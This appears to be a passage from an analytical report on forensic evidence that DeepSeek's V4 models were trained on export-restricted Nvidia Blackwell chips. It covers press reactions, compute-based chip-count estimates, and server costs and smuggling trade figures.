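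In February the US official told Reuters that DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" of American chips, but DeepSeek left this one in. It may not have known the fingerprint existed. Now that DePue has published the method, a developer could avoid leaving a fingerprint by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor or with different software. The method may therefore be less useful for future models, and a missing fingerprint will be weak evidence of which chips a company used.

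### Reactions and replication

Neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia is known to have responded to DePue's findings. Nvidia's "far-fetched" comment, made eleven months earlier, was about the alleged dismantling of data centers.

DePue announced the result more confidently on social media than in the study. *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), in the Polish magazine PC Format, quotes a post in which he claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that four Chinese companies had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. In the study, he called the patterns "strongly suggestive" of Blackwell and wrote that they support but do not prove the conclusion that the models were trained on it. PC Format described the evidence as only circumstantial. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called it "strong evidence" that the companies had trained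 models on these chips.

Both descriptions are reasonable, but they apply to different claims. The evidence that DeepSeek generated V4-Flash's starting values on a 148-core Nvidia chip is close to conclusive. The evidence for V4-Pro is strong but less complete, because DePue couldn't rule out AMD and didn't repeat the result on a physical chip. The evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell for most of the training is circumstantial for both models.

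Two days before DePue published, China Money Network quoted Lian Jye Su, a chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that Chinese companies were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models". Su thought the companies could have smuggled the chips or used them in data centers abroad. He was speaking about the industry in general and did not test DePue's results.

DePue published the code and samples of the weights so that other researchers could repeat some of the experiments. Antipov noted on 16 November that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings, and no full replication is known to have appeared since. Repeating the whole search would take much more work than repeating the V4-Flash test, which should be fairly easy because it needs only a B200 or B300 and DeepSeek's published weights.

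### How many chips V4 would have needed

DePue estimated the number of chips from the amount of arithmetic in each training run. A common rule of thumb is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per active weight for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weight takes about four more. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 trillion trillion operations. V4-Flash has 13 billion active weights and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.5 trillion trillion.

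DePue converted this into a number of chips by dividing it by the speed of a chip, assuming that DeepSeek used 35% of that speed and that the work took two to three months for V4-Pro or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The calculation below follows the same steps with Nvidia's nominal speeds for 16-bit arithmetic.

| | V4-Pro on GB200s | V4-Flash on B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 9.7 trillion trillion | 2.5 trillion trillion |
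| Nominal speed per chip, operations per second | 2,500 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Speed at 35% utilization | 875 trillion | about 790 trillion |
| Length of the run | 2 to 3 months | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Chips needed by this calculation | about 1,400 to 2,100 | about 650 to 870 |
| DePue's best estimate | 2,000 to 2,500 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| DePue's full range | 750 to 6,000 | 250 to 4,500 |

DePue's best estimates are somewhat higher, perhaps because he allowed for work that the simple formula leaves out, such as failed runs and the extra arithmetic for relating distant parts of a long text. The formula also leaves out the reinforcement learning and other training that follow pre-training. For V3.2, the model before V4, these later stages took more than a tenth as much computation as pre-training.

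DeepSeek trained V4 partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which is nominally twice as fast as 16-bit, but assuming 35% of the 16-bit speed gives about the right answer for V3. V3 needed about 3.3 trillion trillion operations, and DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours. Each H800 therefore averaged about 327 trillion useful operations per second, which is 33% of its 16-bit speed but only 17% of its 8-bit speed. DeepSeek may have done better or worse on a new generation of chips.

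DePue did a similar check on V3. His method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. This is encouraging, but it is one model on older hardware, and its approximate training time was already public. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed V4's training time.

The number of chips depends heavily on the assumed length of the run, because the same training needs twice as many chips to finish in half the time. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro for three months at 35% of the 8-bit speed, it would have needed about 710 GB200 chips. If it finished in 38 days at 20% of the 16-bit speed, it would have needed about 5,900. These estimates roughly cover DePue's full range, and neither is absurd.

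### Comparison with the reported number

The reported 2,000 to 2,300 chips would have been enough to train V4. Under the same assumptions, that many B200s could have trained V4-Pro and then V4-Flash in a total of about 11 to 13 weeks. The same number of B100s would have taken roughly 14 to 16 weeks. DeepSeek was already developing its next model when The Information's report appeared in December 2025, and it released V4 in late April, so either schedule is possible.

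The range also overlaps with DePue's best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro. This is only weak confirmation, because his full range is so wide that reports of 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 chips would have fitted it too. The Information's vaguer "several thousand" fits just as well.

The type of chip fits the report less well than the number does. The estimate for V4-Pro matches the reported number, but the model's fingerprint comes from GB200s or GB300s, while PhoneArena wrote about B200s and B100s. V4-Flash's fingerprint fits the B200, but its best estimate is only 1,000 to 1,500 chips. No single V4 model matches both the reported number and the reported type, although 2,000 to 2,300 is well within DePue's full range for V4-Flash.

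If DeepSeek trained each model on the type of chip that produced its starting values, it must have used different chips for the two models. DePue's best estimates then add up to 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwell chips. That total would fit "several thousand" better than 2,000 to 2,300, unless the smaller number referred to just one of the clusters. The estimates also cover only the final training runs. DeepSeek would have needed more computing power for experiments, though it could have used its older chips for those.

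DePue has little confidence in his estimates, and he seems to have raised them soon after publication. By 16 November, when Antipov wrote about the study, the estimate for V4-Pro was about 3,000 chips, which no longer overlaps with the reported range. Antipov also gives a total of about 12,000 chips (range 7,000 to 22,000) for five training runs by the four companies. DePue's original best estimates for the same runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250.

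The agreement depends on which week's estimate one uses, so it is weak evidence for an exact count. But the calculation does show that the reported number is realistic. By contrast, training V4-Pro on 50 of these chips would have taken about eight years.

### The reported number in servers and dollars

The 250 to 288 eight-GPU servers would fill 63 to 72 racks at four servers per rack, which could fit in one room of an ordinary large data center. They would weigh at least 25 tonnes and draw around 4 megawatts at full load, before cooling. Moving them would be a large freight job but wouldn't take many ships.

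At the mid-2025 Chinese price of $420,000 to $490,000 per server, the servers would cost roughly $105 million to $141 million, or $52,500 to $61,000 per chip. This excludes the network that connects the servers, the building and the electricity.

Trade statistics provide a rough check on the price. In *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculated an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers in Malaysian and Indonesian trade data. At those values, 250 to 288 servers would cost about $88 million to $130 million. The average includes some cheaper servers without AI chips, and it rose sharply in 2026, so it only approximates the price of a B200 server in 2025. But it is close enough to suggest that the Chinese dealers' prices were realistic.

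Unemployment Labs used a higher cost of about $70,000 per chip, based on a project for ByteDance in Malaysia. At that rate, 2,000 to 2,300 chips would cost $140 million to $161 million. The figure may be higher because it includes networking and other equipment, which a price for servers alone leaves out.

If the chips had instead come in GB200 racks, as V4-Pro's fingerprint suggests for at least some of DeepSeek's hardware, 2,000 to 2,300 GPUs would fill 28 to 32 racks. At around $3 million each, the racks would cost $84 million to $96 million before any smuggler's markup, which is of the same order as the cost of eight-GPU servers.

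Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and the servers attributed to DeepSeek would account for less than 0.3% of that. Part of the public evidence for the larger figure is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts imports by where they were made, while Taiwan counts exports by where it ships them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China, and the statistics don't identify the buyers.
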